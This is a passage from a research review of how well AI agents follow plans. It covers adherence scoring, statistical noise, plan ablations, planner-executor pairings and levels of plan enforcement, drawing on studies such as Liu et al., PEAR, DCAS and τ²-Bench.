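### How reliable the scores are

These comparisons depend on researchers being able to tell which runs followed the plan. They can do so for single actions in the four-phase plan. Two researchers from Liu et al. labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels, and agreement among the three sets of labels gave a kappa of 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample took the first occurrence of each phase in 80 runs. Since 320 is exactly four per run, every sampled run apparently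 contained all four phases, so the check is less informative about runs in which the software found a phase missing.

Free-form plans are much harder to score. Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker that matches each step of a declared plan to the executor's actions. It counts the plan as preserved only if every step it can score has a match in the right order, though other actions may come in between. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the checker and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people, who disagreed on 29 of the runs.

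One of Oota and colleagues' sample runs shows how such disagreements could arise. The plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. The executor tried to pick up both at once, then put the first on the sofa and went back for the second. A strict reader could say it broke the planned order, while a lenient reader could say it carried out the plan after a false start.

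The checker is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, but this is a low standard. Better rules would not help much until people agree on what following a plan means.

The all-or-nothing criterion also makes longer plans less likely to count as followed. If each step has an 85% chance of a match, independently of the others, a four-step plan passes 52% of the time and a ten-step plan 20%. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, 37% of plans with four or five steps passed, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Harder tasks probably tend to have longer plans, so the scoring reintroduces task difficulty as a confound.

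A language model can judge adherence instead. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, had Claude Sonnet 4 score plan adherence from 0 to 3 in logs of a research agent that searches the web. On 59 test runs, its scores correlated at 0.92 with a human annotator's. When Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores, the model and the annotator agreed on 86% of runs. The model's scores were also fairly consistent when it scored the same runs five times.

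The judge was less accurate at finding particular departures from the plan. It caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had marked, but only 52% of the errors it reported were ones they had marked. Jia and colleagues argue that the true figure is higher, because the judge sometimes found real errors that the annotators had missed. They didn't use this judge on their coding runs because the coding agent never wrote down an explicit plan, so the judge's accuracy on plans like the four-phase one is unknown.

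A judge that reads the whole log may also be influenced by the result. Oota and colleagues used a model judge alongside their checker and told the judge not to assume that a step had been completed just because the task succeeded. They also told it to score against the revised plan if the executor officially changes the plan, so an executor can drop a step from its plan and still get full marks.

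### What noisy scores do to an estimate

Random errors in scoring adherence make its effect look smaller. Suppose half of all runs follow the plan, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If a checker mislabels a random 20% of runs, a fifth of each labelled group belongs in the other. The runs labelled adherent then succeed 58% of the time and the others 52%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10.

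An error rate of 20% is realistic. Under the same assumptions, two raters who each independently mislabel 20% of runs would agree on 68% of them, with a kappa of 0.36. That is close to what Oota and colleagues' annotators reached, which was 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.35. A comparison based on labels like theirs might therefore show only about 60% of the true gap.

The same noise *inflates* the estimated complier average effect, which is calculated by dividing by the measured change in adherence, which the noise shrinks. In the earlier example, a 5-point loss and a rise in adherence from 20% to 50% gave an estimate of about 17 points. A checker with a 20% error rate would report a rise from 32% to 50%, so the 5-point loss would be divided by 0.18 instead of 0.3, giving an estimate of about 28 points.

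Labeling errors that depend on whether the run succeeded are worse, because they can make an effect appear when there is none. Suppose the plan makes no difference, half of all runs follow it, and every run has a 50% chance of success. If a judge mislabels a fifth of the failed runs that followed the plan as non-adherent, but makes no other mistakes, the runs it labels adherent succeed 56% of the time and the others 45%, so following the plan appears to raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

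Comparing success rates between runs assigned an advisory plan and runs assigned an enforced one avoids these errors, because it groups runs by their assigned set-up and doesn't require adherence scores. The scores are then used only to check that enforcement changed what the executor did.

### What logs can still show

Logs are good evidence of what agents do. In Liu and colleagues' logs, every model except Devstral-small tended to skip reproduction under the standard plan, so an overseer can see which approved step to watch. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs and finds that coding agents with nearly equal success rates can have consistently different workflows. This finding doesn't show what would happen if software forced one agent to adopt another's workflow.

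Repeated runs allow a fairer comparison than either of Mehtiyev and Assunção's because they hold both the model and the task fixed. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times. DeepSeek-R1 solved 210 of the 497 tasks on some runs but not others, and GPT-5 mini had 96 such tasks. A researcher could use these tasks to check whether a model's successful runs followed the plan more closely than its failed runs on the same task.

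Crashes and unfinished runs would still distort the comparison if the score covered the whole run. A better score would cover only what happens before the first edit, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug by then, and would leave out runs that never made an edit. The quality of the eventual patch can't influence that score, but luck in the opening steps can, since an agent that happens to open the right file early may find it easier both to reproduce the bug and to fix it.

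To remove that confound as well, a researcher can take a saved run at the point where the executor was about to leave the plan and continue it many times, half with the planned step and half with the executor's own choice. This is an experiment rather than a study of logs, but the researcher can use the logs to find where to split the run.

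## Experiments that remove, damage or perfect the plan

When researchers deliberately change the plan, they avoid the main weakness of logs, because they decide which runs get which plan instead of leaving that to the executor. Liu and colleagues did this by varying the four-phase plan for fixing bugs. The plan was always advisory, so these experiments measure the effect of the plan itself, not the cost of enforcing it.

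### Results by plan

The first row of this table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model solved with the standard plan. The other rows describe the change from that share.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.3% | 64.8% | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| None | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop | Largest drop |
| No reproduction | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Large drop, malformed tool calls on 349 tasks |
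| No validation | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop | Large drop, most runs ended early |
| Existing tests run at start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop | Very low success, malformed tool calls |
| Summary of changes added | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large drop, malformed tool calls on 413 tasks |

Moving bug reproduction to after the patch slightly helped DeepSeek-V3, which solved 196 issues instead of 191. The change moderately hurt GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, although Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first most of the time.

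A gain of five issues could easily be due to chance. Over three runs of the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 solved 174 of the 497 issues in some runs but not others. If a model has probability p of solving an issue on any run, the probability of mixed results over three runs is 3p(1 − p), three times the variance of a single result. The variance of one run's total is therefore about 174 ÷ 3 = 58, and the difference between two runs' totals has a standard deviation of √(2 × 58), or about 11 issues.

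The same calculation gives about 8 issues for GPT-5 mini, 11 for Devstral-small and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. If each altered plan ran once per task, as the total number of runs suggests, a change of less than about 3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, or 4 to 5 points for the others, could easily be noise, so most of the "small" and "minimal" drops in the table probably don't need an explanation.

### Why a damaged plan can be worse than none

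Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The best evidence comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, because DeepSeek-R1 was the model with widespread tool-call failures. GPT-5 mini's performance fell only a little without a plan but a great deal when the plan ended at the patch. It normally uses validation to catch and improve bad patches, and without that phase it submitted patches too early. Devstral-small's performance also fell only a little without a plan, and clearly more when the plan left out reproduction.

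Both models wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. Without a plan, they fell back on their trained habit of reproducing bugs.

Even an advisory plan can therefore do harm. An executor that is free to depart from the plan can ignore a useless step, but it must generate a missing step itself. An engineer who approves a plan that omits testing, assuming the agent will test its work anyway, may get less testing than with no plan.

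Deleting the plan did help on some tasks. Without it, GPT-5 mini solved 34 issues that it hadn't solved with the standard plan. Devstral-small solved 28 such issues, DeepSeek-V3 solved 23 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the model following the standard plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the right patch, possibly from memory.

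Those counts shrink to 4, 16, 4 and 7 when they include only tasks on which the model had failed all three standard runs. Even these may be mostly due to chance. The plan without validation produced similar counts of 7, 19, 5 and 1, which Liu and colleagues suspect reflect leftover randomness because the agents had validated their patches anyway. A model that solves a task one time in five with the standard plan will still fail three runs in a row about half the time, so three failures don't prove that it can't solve the task with that plan.

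### DeepSeek-R1's losses

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, yet its performance fell the most when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that even a poorly followed plan can help. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models mostly read some code and then patched it, with little or no testing.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek-R1 performs worse whenever its instructions change. The plan with a closing summary helps test this, because the summary can't affect whether the patch works. The other three models performed about as well with the summary as without it. DeepSeek-R1 made malformed tool calls in 413 of its 497 runs with the summary. If none of those runs produced a working patch, it solved at most 84 issues, compared with about 196 under the standard plan.

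A harmless extra step therefore seems to have cut DeepSeek-R1's successes by more than half. The same fault affected its runs with no reproduction, with no validation and with existing tests added, so those results are poor evidence about plan quality. Liu and colleagues don't report how many calls were malformed in the runs with no plan. If the fault was common there too, some of the loss came from formatting rather than missing guidance.

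Dropping the crashed runs would not solve this, because each plan would then have a different set of tasks. A better fix would be to make the software accept the malformed tool calls, which DeepSeek-R1 had written as plain text, and rerun everything. Rewording the standard plan without changing its steps would also help.

### Giving the agent a correct plan

Researchers can also supply a plan that will work if the executor carries it out. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *τ²-Bench* for technical support at a phone company. In each task, a customer's phone has several faults, such as airplane mode being on or roaming being off. The agent can change settings on the customer's account, but only the customer, simulated by another model, can change settings on the phone.

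The benchmark has a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 114 phone-support tasks, because software builds each task from faults with known fixes and checks that the problem remains until every fix is in place. In the *oracle-plan* condition, the agent receives this sequence at the start, including the steps that the customer must take.

Without the oracle plan, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and its reasoning model o4-mini solved 42%. Both solved more tasks with the plan but still failed some. o4-mini gained more, so the benefit of the same correct plan depended on which model executed it.

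The remaining failures can't be due to a wrong plan. Many probably come from the difficulty of guiding the customer. In a separate condition without an oracle plan, the agent controlled the customer's tools itself, and success was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini than in the ordinary set-up. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, and human annotators who checked 50 phone-support conversations found three in which such a mistake made the task impossible.

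Barres and colleagues then replaced the company's policy document with one that gave a detailed workflow for each type of problem. This helped both models slightly in the ordinary condition and when they controlled all the tools, but made both worse when they had the oracle plan. Barres and colleagues suggest that the workflow confused agents that already had the right sequence, but they did not test this.

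Their explanation is plausible because a troubleshooting workflow is also a plan. The workflow is for diagnosing the problem, while the oracle plan starts from the answer, so the two could conflict about the agent's next step. Scoring each run's adherence to both would be one way to check this. The same conflict could easily occur outside a benchmark, where an approved plan often shares the context with built-in instructions that the user never sees.

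### Separating the plan from the answer

The oracle plan gives the agent information as well as steps. An agent that reads "turn off airplane mode" learns that airplane mode is on, which it would otherwise have to ask the customer about. Comparing this agent with one that has no plan therefore mixes the benefit of having steps with the benefit of knowing what is wrong.

To separate them, the free-acting agent needs the same information in the form of notes. The notes might list the phone's faults without saying what to do or in what order. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

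| What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 40% |
| Notes listing the faults | 65% |
| Oracle plan as advice | 70% |
| Oracle plan, enforced | 67% |

The information raises the agent's success rate by 25 points, having it as a plan adds 5, and enforcing the plan subtracts 3. The adherence cost is therefore 3 points, but someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that making an agent follow a plan raises its success rate by 27 points.

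Notes can't always be free of instructions. For example, telling a support agent that airplane mode is on more or less tells it what to do. Information and instructions are easier to separate in software repair, where notes could name the faulty function without telling the agent to write a test before editing it.

The standard plan in Liu and colleagues' experiments doesn't have this problem, because its four phases are the same for every bug and give the executor no information about any particular one. Task-specific plans usually do give the executor some information about the task, especially if the planner has already read the code or is a stronger model than the executor.

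### Can a judge recognise a good plan?

Scoring plans before execution would let researchers compare runs with equally good plans without constructing the plans themselves. Oota and colleagues used Google's Gemma-4-26B to score plans for the household tasks in ALFWorld from 0 to 3. They gave the model the goal, the available tools and the plan, but nothing that happened afterwards. The score was based on whether the plan covered the goal, used suitable tools and put clear steps in a sensible order.

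The scores hardly predicted success. Oota and colleagues calculated 20 correlations between the two, one for each combination of two models, five ways of using a plan and two random seeds. The correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.181, and 11 were negative. Each covered 134 tasks, a sample size at which chance alone produces a correlation beyond about ±0.17 one time in 20, and one of the 20 was that large.

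Plan quality could matter in this game even if its correlation with success is low, because the scores had little room to vary. Nine of the ten average scores were between 2.44 and 2.84 out of 3, so the judge must have rated most plans highly. If an average of 2.84 came only from twos and threes, 16% of the plans would have scored 2. If those plans succeeded 47% of the time and the others 67%, the correlation between score and success would be only about 0.15, despite the 20-point difference.

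Qwen3.6's plans for the search method, which tries several candidate plans, are the one group with more room, and they support this reading slightly. They had the lowest average score, 1.94, and the highest correlations, 0.158 and 0.181. By contrast, the plans DeepSeek-V4 wrote for step-by-step execution averaged 2.84 and had correlations of −0.025 and −0.061. These two slightly negative results make a 20-point effect unlikely in that group, but they can't exclude a smaller one.

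The judge may also have been measuring the wrong thing. It had to decide whether the plan was a good strategy when the model wrote it, and in ALFWorld the model often doesn't yet know where an object is. A plan to look for a tomato in the fridge and a plan to look on the countertop are then equally reasonable. The judge can correctly give both a 3, even though one may be much more likely to succeed because of where the tomato actually is.

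So the weak correlations are evidence against using this judge to control for plan quality, and much weaker evidence that quality is unimportant. A more direct measure would be how often a capable executor succeeds when it carries out each plan several times. This takes more runs, but it measures plan quality as defined.

### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can change a plan before an agent carries it out. The 248 participants worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

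The researchers chose three tasks for which the original plan had a flaw and three for which it was correct. They rated every edited plan from 1 to 5. The effect of editing is clearest when the agent then worked automatically, because the participants could influence the result only through the plan:

| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, with editing | Success, unedited | Success, with editing |
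|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip planning | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing improved one flawed plan and made all three correct plans worse. Only the currency and alarm tasks had statistically significant changes in success, and these went in opposite directions.

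The alarm task is good evidence that plan quality affects results. When He and colleagues left out the plans that editing had made worse, the success rate with editing was 94%, almost the same as the 95% without it. Damaged plans therefore explain nearly all of the 20-point loss. The participants were online workers who had been given a short tutorial. Engineers reviewing plans for their own code would presumably do less damage.

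Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. Across all tasks, plan quality correlated at 0.40 with correct execution, much higher than anything Oota and colleagues found. This may be partly because the ratings varied more in this study. But they varied mostly from task to task, so the correlation partly reflects which tasks were hard. The unedited credit card plan scored 3 and worked 78% of the time, while the trip plan scored 5 and worked 6% of the time.

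The trip plan failed because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting participants correct its actions raised success on that task from 6% to 23%. Overall, about a third of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan failed. In almost all of these, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or produced no valid action.

People were also poor at noticing flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan. For the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and condition. One participant reported leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine". A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good, and a team that enforces approved plans will sometimes enforce bad ones.

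### Holding the plan fixed

Unless researchers deliberately give the advisory and enforced runs the same plan, differences in the plans' steps, wording or information can create a gap in success between the runs. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans for ALFWorld averaged 6.2 steps, while the plans for one of the enforced programs averaged 13.1, so any difference in success between those two set-ups could come partly from the plans. Saving one plan per task and using it in both would remove that possibility.

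A fixed plan keeps its original flaws, and enforcing it can make them more harmful. The currency task in He and colleagues' study is an extreme case. The original plan put two transactions into one step, but the software turned each step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened. Participants who could only supervise the execution could not add a step, and their success rate was 0%. An advisory version of the same plan might have done no harm, because the agent could have made the second transaction anyway. To find out how much the performance loss from adherence depends on such flaws, researchers could measure it for several plans of known quality, such as a correct one, a standard one and one with a missing phase.

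A plan that is good for one model can also be bad for another, even on the same tasks. A plan without validation badly hurt GPT-5 mini but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan. Adding the project's existing tests to the plan made little difference to GPT-5 mini, which already ran them without being told to, but hurt DeepSeek-V3, which did not. The long test output seems to have distracted DeepSeek-V3 from finding the bug.

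## Experiments that pair different planners and executors

Some systems have one model write the plan and another carry it out. Execution is much longer than the plan, so a team can save money by using a cheaper model for it. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the executor typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner.

A difference in ability between the planner and the executor can make adherence look more or less harmful to performance than it is. A strong executor may do much worse following a weaker model's plan than it would alone, so adherence seems harmful. When the planner is the stronger model, the executor may do better than it would alone, and adherence seems harmless or even beneficial.

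### Why both models must also run alone

In this invented example, a weak and a strong model each work alone, and then with plans that either of them wrote:

| Plan | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (model works alone) | 40% | 70% |
| Weak model's plan, as advice | 41% | 66% |
| Weak model's plan, enforced | 38% | 50% |
| Strong model's plan, as advice | 57% | 71% |
| Strong model's plan, enforced | 55% | 68% |

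The weak executor solves 55% of tasks when software makes it follow the strong model's plan and 57% when it gets the same plan as advice, so enforcing the plan lowers its success rate by only 2 points. The 55% rate is 15 points lower than the strong model achieves alone and 15 points higher than the weak model achieves alone.

A team needs to run each model alone to measure both what the plan adds and what performance is lost by using the cheaper executor. Comparing the pair only with the strong model can't show whether the plan helped. If the weak model solved 55% alone, the plan would have added nothing, but the pair would still be 15 points behind the strong model. Comparing the pair only with the weak model doesn't show how much better the strong model would have done by itself.

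In the opposite pairing, the strong executor scores 70% alone and 50% when software enforces the weak model's plan. Receiving the plan as advice lowers the score by 4 points, and enforcing it lowers the score by another 16. This adherence cost of 16 points compares with only 3 points when the plan is the strong executor's own.

### Weak planners in PEAR

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how success changes with the choice of planner and executor. It ran each pairing five times on 84 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. The planner wrote a list of tool calls with their arguments, and the executor was told to carry out the steps exactly in order.

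Two of the model families include every combination of a weaker and a stronger model:

| Planner | Weaker model executes | Stronger model executes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (weaker) | 29.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (stronger) | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 nano (weaker) | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 mini (stronger) | 71.8% | 70.2% |

A better executor could not make up for a weak planner. When Gemini 2.0 Flash planned, the stronger executor added only 4 points, compared with 24 when Gemini 2.5 Flash planned. When GPT-5 nano planned, the stronger executor scored 9 points lower than the weaker one. That difference is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that a better executor does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

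Dong and colleagues conclude that the planner matters more than the executor. The Gemini results support this by a modest margin. Upgrading the planner adds 21 points and upgrading the executor adds 14, averaged over both orders of making the upgrades. Success rates varied much less in the families without a very weak model, ranging from 77% to 85% across the five Claude pairings and from 75% to 79% across the four DeepSeek pairings.

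The planner can also affect success after its first plan, because it could inspect the results and plan again. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success was 58% when only the planner could remember earlier steps and 27% when neither model could. A weak planner may therefore lower success partly by reacting badly to results.

The number of planning rounds also affected success. When Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds, the success rate with GPT-5 planning for GPT-5 nano rose from 72% to 87%, whereas changing the executor paired with GPT-5 had shifted the rate by at most 4 percentage points.

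None of these models did the tasks without the split between planner and executor, so the 29.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles could reflect the model's limits on these tasks or be partly due to the split.

### When the executor matters more

On other tasks, the executor matters more than the planner. Jiang and colleagues tested all 16 pairings of four commercial models on five benchmarks, along with some open models. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, gave opposite results on two of the benchmarks:

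| Planner and executor | Medical records | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Large and small | 88.0% | 20.0% |
| Small and large | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Large and large | 92.0% | 57.3% |

A larger planner raised success on medical records by about 30 points, while a larger executor made little difference. On financial documents, the larger executor added more than 30 points, and the larger planner seemed to make results slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. Each medical question mainly requires choosing the right way to query the records system, which a plan can specify, while the financial questions require a long search through documents.

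The executor also mattered more than the planner for olympiad mathematics and open-ended tool use. For software repair, which of the two mattered more depended on the models compared. PEAR's finding about weak planners therefore doesn't hold for all tasks.

The software repair results show both distortions with the same two models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from the same source as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 solved 68.2% when it both planned and executed, but only 48.1% with plans from the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax solved 20.2% when it did both, and 76.2% with plans from GPT-5.4.

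MiniMax's 56-point gain is probably measured from too low a baseline, the 20.2% it solved with its own plans. MiniMax also solved 60.1% with plans from Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.7% with plans from GLM-5.1, so it can evidently fix bugs, and its own plans may have held it back. It might solve far more than 20.2% without any plan. A model that plans for itself is still working under a plan, so its score can't replace a run without one.

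### Bad plans and plans that don't fit

Two other models from the same experiment show why a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the plan was bad:

| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Opus 4.6 executes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% |

Opus 4.6 solved 66.4% of the issues with its own plans, so they seem to be reasonable plans that GPT-5.4, for some reason, could not use. Someone who tested only GPT-5.4 as the executor would conclude that Opus 4.6 writes bad plans.

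A bad plan fails with most competent executors, for example because it patches the wrong file. A plan with poor *fit* works for one competent executor but not another, perhaps because it leaves out details that only one of them can fill in. A bad plan needs different steps, while a plan with poor fit may only need rewording or a different executor.

To tell them apart, researchers need at least two executors and two sets of plans. A judge that reads only the plan, like the one Oota and colleagues used, can't assess fit unless it is told which model will carry out the plan.

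Jiang and colleagues report 95% margins of about 2 to 3 points, but with 300 tasks the margins should be about 5 points. The 35-point difference between the two executors is still too large to be chance, but the 8-point advantage of the GPT-5.4 and MiniMax pair over GPT-5.4 in both roles is less certain.

The poor fit may have a trivial cause. GLM-5.1 solved only 32% with Opus 4.6's plans but 72% with plans from much smaller open models. Both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 might have misread the format of Opus 4.6's plans, much as changed instructions caused DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls. Such a fault would lower the pair's score, and it would be a mistake to attribute the lower score to the planner's strategy or to adherence.

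### Sonnet's plans and Opus's plans

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) kept the executor fixed and changed only the source of the plan. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, running in Claude Code on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. It was instructed to follow the plan, but the plan was advisory.

| Source of the plan | Issues solved |
|---|---|
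| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% and 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% and 57.8% |

Each Claude planner has two results because the researchers tried two settings. In one, Claude Code used the chosen planner for everything during planning. In the other, it could use lighter models for some subtasks, such as finding files.

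Sonnet 4.5's plans led to more solved issues than Opus 4.5's, even though Opus is the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may require reasoning that a 30B model can't do reliably, while Sonnet's may be more explicit. They also suggest that Claude Code may suit Sonnet better, since people mainly use it with models of that class.

Only the explanation about reasoning concerns the fit between plan and executor. If Claude Code helps Sonnet write better plans, those plans should also work better with other executors. Researchers could test this by saving Sonnet's and Opus's plans and giving both sets to a stronger executor. If Opus's plans then did better, that would suggest the original difference came from fit.

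Sonnet's lead may also be due to chance. It is 9 issues in one setting and 18 in the other, and the two Opus results differ from each other by 9. The repeated runs by Liu and colleagues suggest that two runs of the same system on these tasks typically differ by around 10 issues. A lead of 9 is therefore well within the range expected by chance, and even 18 is not conclusive.

The 15-point gain from using Sonnet's plan instead of no plan is much too large to be noise, but better steps don't explain all of it. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the executor began its 100 turns, so its plan could include the bug's location, much as the oracle plan identified which phone settings were wrong. Planning for itself with the same 500-turn limit raised the executor's success rate by 5.4 points. The other 9.6 points come from some mixture of Sonnet's better diagnosis and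 better steps.

The same result looks like a loss when compared with a strong frontier model working alone, which Thangarajah and colleagues say solves more than 74% of these issues with a minimal set of tools. With Sonnet's plan, the executor scores about 15 points higher than it does alone but at least 16 points lower than the frontier model, though the comparison is rough because the surrounding software differs. Neither difference measures how much plan adherence lowers performance, since nobody enforced the plan.

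### Instructions that weak models don't carry out

A weak model can also fail with good instructions because it doesn't carry them out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, gave seven models human-written skills for 607 tasks. On average across the tasks, the skills helped every model slightly, and stronger models did not clearly benefit more.

The researchers then selected 103 tasks on which a skill raised stronger models' scores by at least 10 points, and by at least 10 points more than it raised weak models' scores. On those tasks the strongest models gained 29.2 points on average and the weak ones 1.2. The selection rule guaranteed a large difference, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

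Among the weak models' runs that still failed with a skill, 86% broke a requirement stated in it, so most of these failures were not due to a gap in the instructions. But the figure doesn't show that the models read a requirement and disregarded it. In 51 of the 131 failures that the researchers labelled, the most common type, the run produced no output, for instance because the model stopped after a tool error. Such a run will break most requirements however the model interpreted them. Knowing how many successful runs broke a requirement would also help, because some requirements may not affect the result.

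Yang and colleagues tested fit more directly by having a strong model, Kimi-K3, rewrite the skills to be easier for weak models to follow. Kimi-K3 had detailed guidance to put the task first, name the tools that the executor could call, say when each requirement counts as done, and end with a check. The average score of three weak models rose from 0.294 to 0.387.

Some of that rise may have come from selecting tasks on which the weak models had gained little, since a model that did badly by chance tends to do better the next time. Comparing two rewrites avoids this problem. Each weak executor scored 5 to 6 points higher with skills rewritten under the detailed guidance than with skills rewritten under a one-sentence request to make them work for all models. This is decent evidence that the fit between skill and executor matters, although the added checks may also have improved the skills'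 content.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a planner's information reaches the executor's actions. Only the planner and a verifier could read the full requirements, while the executor had a short brief and the planner's messages. On average, those messages contained 79% of the key terms in the requirements, but the executor's tool calls and their results contained only 24%. The share of information that reaches the executor's actions is probably higher than 24%, because the executor can satisfy a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, an executor may not act on everything in a complete plan.

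### Four planners with one executor

If planners differ mainly in how well they work with a particular executor, a ranking of planners will depend on the executor. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) compared models at Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Four models played against each other, each aiming to control 65% of the board.

In one tournament, each model did its own planning and execution. In another, each model planned and Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, executed for all four:

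| Planner | Wins, own execution | Wins, shared executor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI's model | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

With the shared executor, the differences between the four planners nearly vanished. If the planners were equally good, differences at least this large would occur about 82% of the time (p ≈ 0.82). Ekne concludes that much of the original difference came from the whole system rather than planning alone.

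The fall in Gemini's wins from 20 to 8 is hard to attribute to chance, so its lead did shrink. But 32 games are too few to show that the planners are equally good. Claude's 10 wins are compatible with a true win rate from about 18% to 49%, and Kimi's 6 wins with a rate from about 9% to 35%. If one planner would win 40% of games in the long run and the other three 20% each, a standard test on 32 games would detect that difference only about a third of the time.

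The field also changed, because OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.1 in one tournament and GPT-5.5 in the other. A weaker executor may also hide differences between planners. In PEAR, the two Gemini planners were 31 points apart with the stronger executor but only 11 with the weaker one. The Risk planners might therefore differ more with an executor that made better use of their plans.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they assigned three models to the planner, executor and verifier roles in all 27 possible combinations. The choice of planner made no clear difference, while one company's model was about 3 points better than the others as an executor. They used only 25 tasks, and the ranking of the combinations changed considerably when they repeated the experiment.

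### Pairs tested against both models alone

Ekne also ran a comparison like those in the invented grid. Three setups competed in 15 games: Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, Gemini 3 Flash alone, and a pair in which Pro planned and Flash executed. The pair won 8 games, Pro alone won 4, and Flash alone won 3. The pair cost less than half as much as Pro alone, about $2.80 compared with $6.28.

Combining the two models in a plan-bound pair seems to have improved performance over using either alone. The evidence is thin, because if all three systems were equally good, the pair would still win 8 or more games about 9% of the time. Speed could also explain the result. Each turn had a 90-second limit for planning and another for execution, so a faster executor could gain an advantage by making more moves. A test without the time limits would show how much of the pair's lead depends on speed.

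## Experiments that change how strictly the plan binds

PEAR and DCAS instruct their executors to follow the plan, but an executor can disregard an instruction. Software can also restrict what the executor may do next, either loosely or tightly. An experiment that varied only how tight this restriction is would measure the adherence cost directly. Oota and colleagues came close, but their plans also differed between set-ups.

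### From advice to a fixed plan

There are at least five common levels of strictness, from loosest to strictest:

| Level | What the executor can do |
|---|---|
| Plan shown once | Depart from the plan at any point |
| Plan repeated | Depart from the plan, but it regularly sees the plan again |
| Revision on failure | Change the plan only when an action fails |
| Revision at set intervals | Change the plan only after a fixed number of steps |
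| No revision | Carry out the original plan to the end |

A plan that the executor sees once or repeatedly is still advisory. At the other levels, software enforces the current plan between revisions.

A plan usually binds less strictly when the model can revise it after a failure than when it can revise only at set intervals, because the model can repair a broken plan at once. If the intervals are very short, the plan binds less strictly under interval revision, since a model that can revise after every step has more freedom than one that must wait for an error.

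An executor can follow the latest version of its plan perfectly and still do little of what the overseer approved. Researchers should therefore also compare its actions with the original plan, and report whether revisions need new approval.

### Advice and enforcement on four benchmarks

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 from Mind2Web, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 204 from WebArena. They ran each set-up with three random seeds and a limit of 24 steps in the environment. Besides the runs with no plan and with an advisory plan, they had four programs that enforce different kinds of plan:

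- The **fixed** program has the model write a complete plan and never changes it. The executor can use a result to work out how to do the current step, but not to change which step comes next.
- The **sequential** program lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result.
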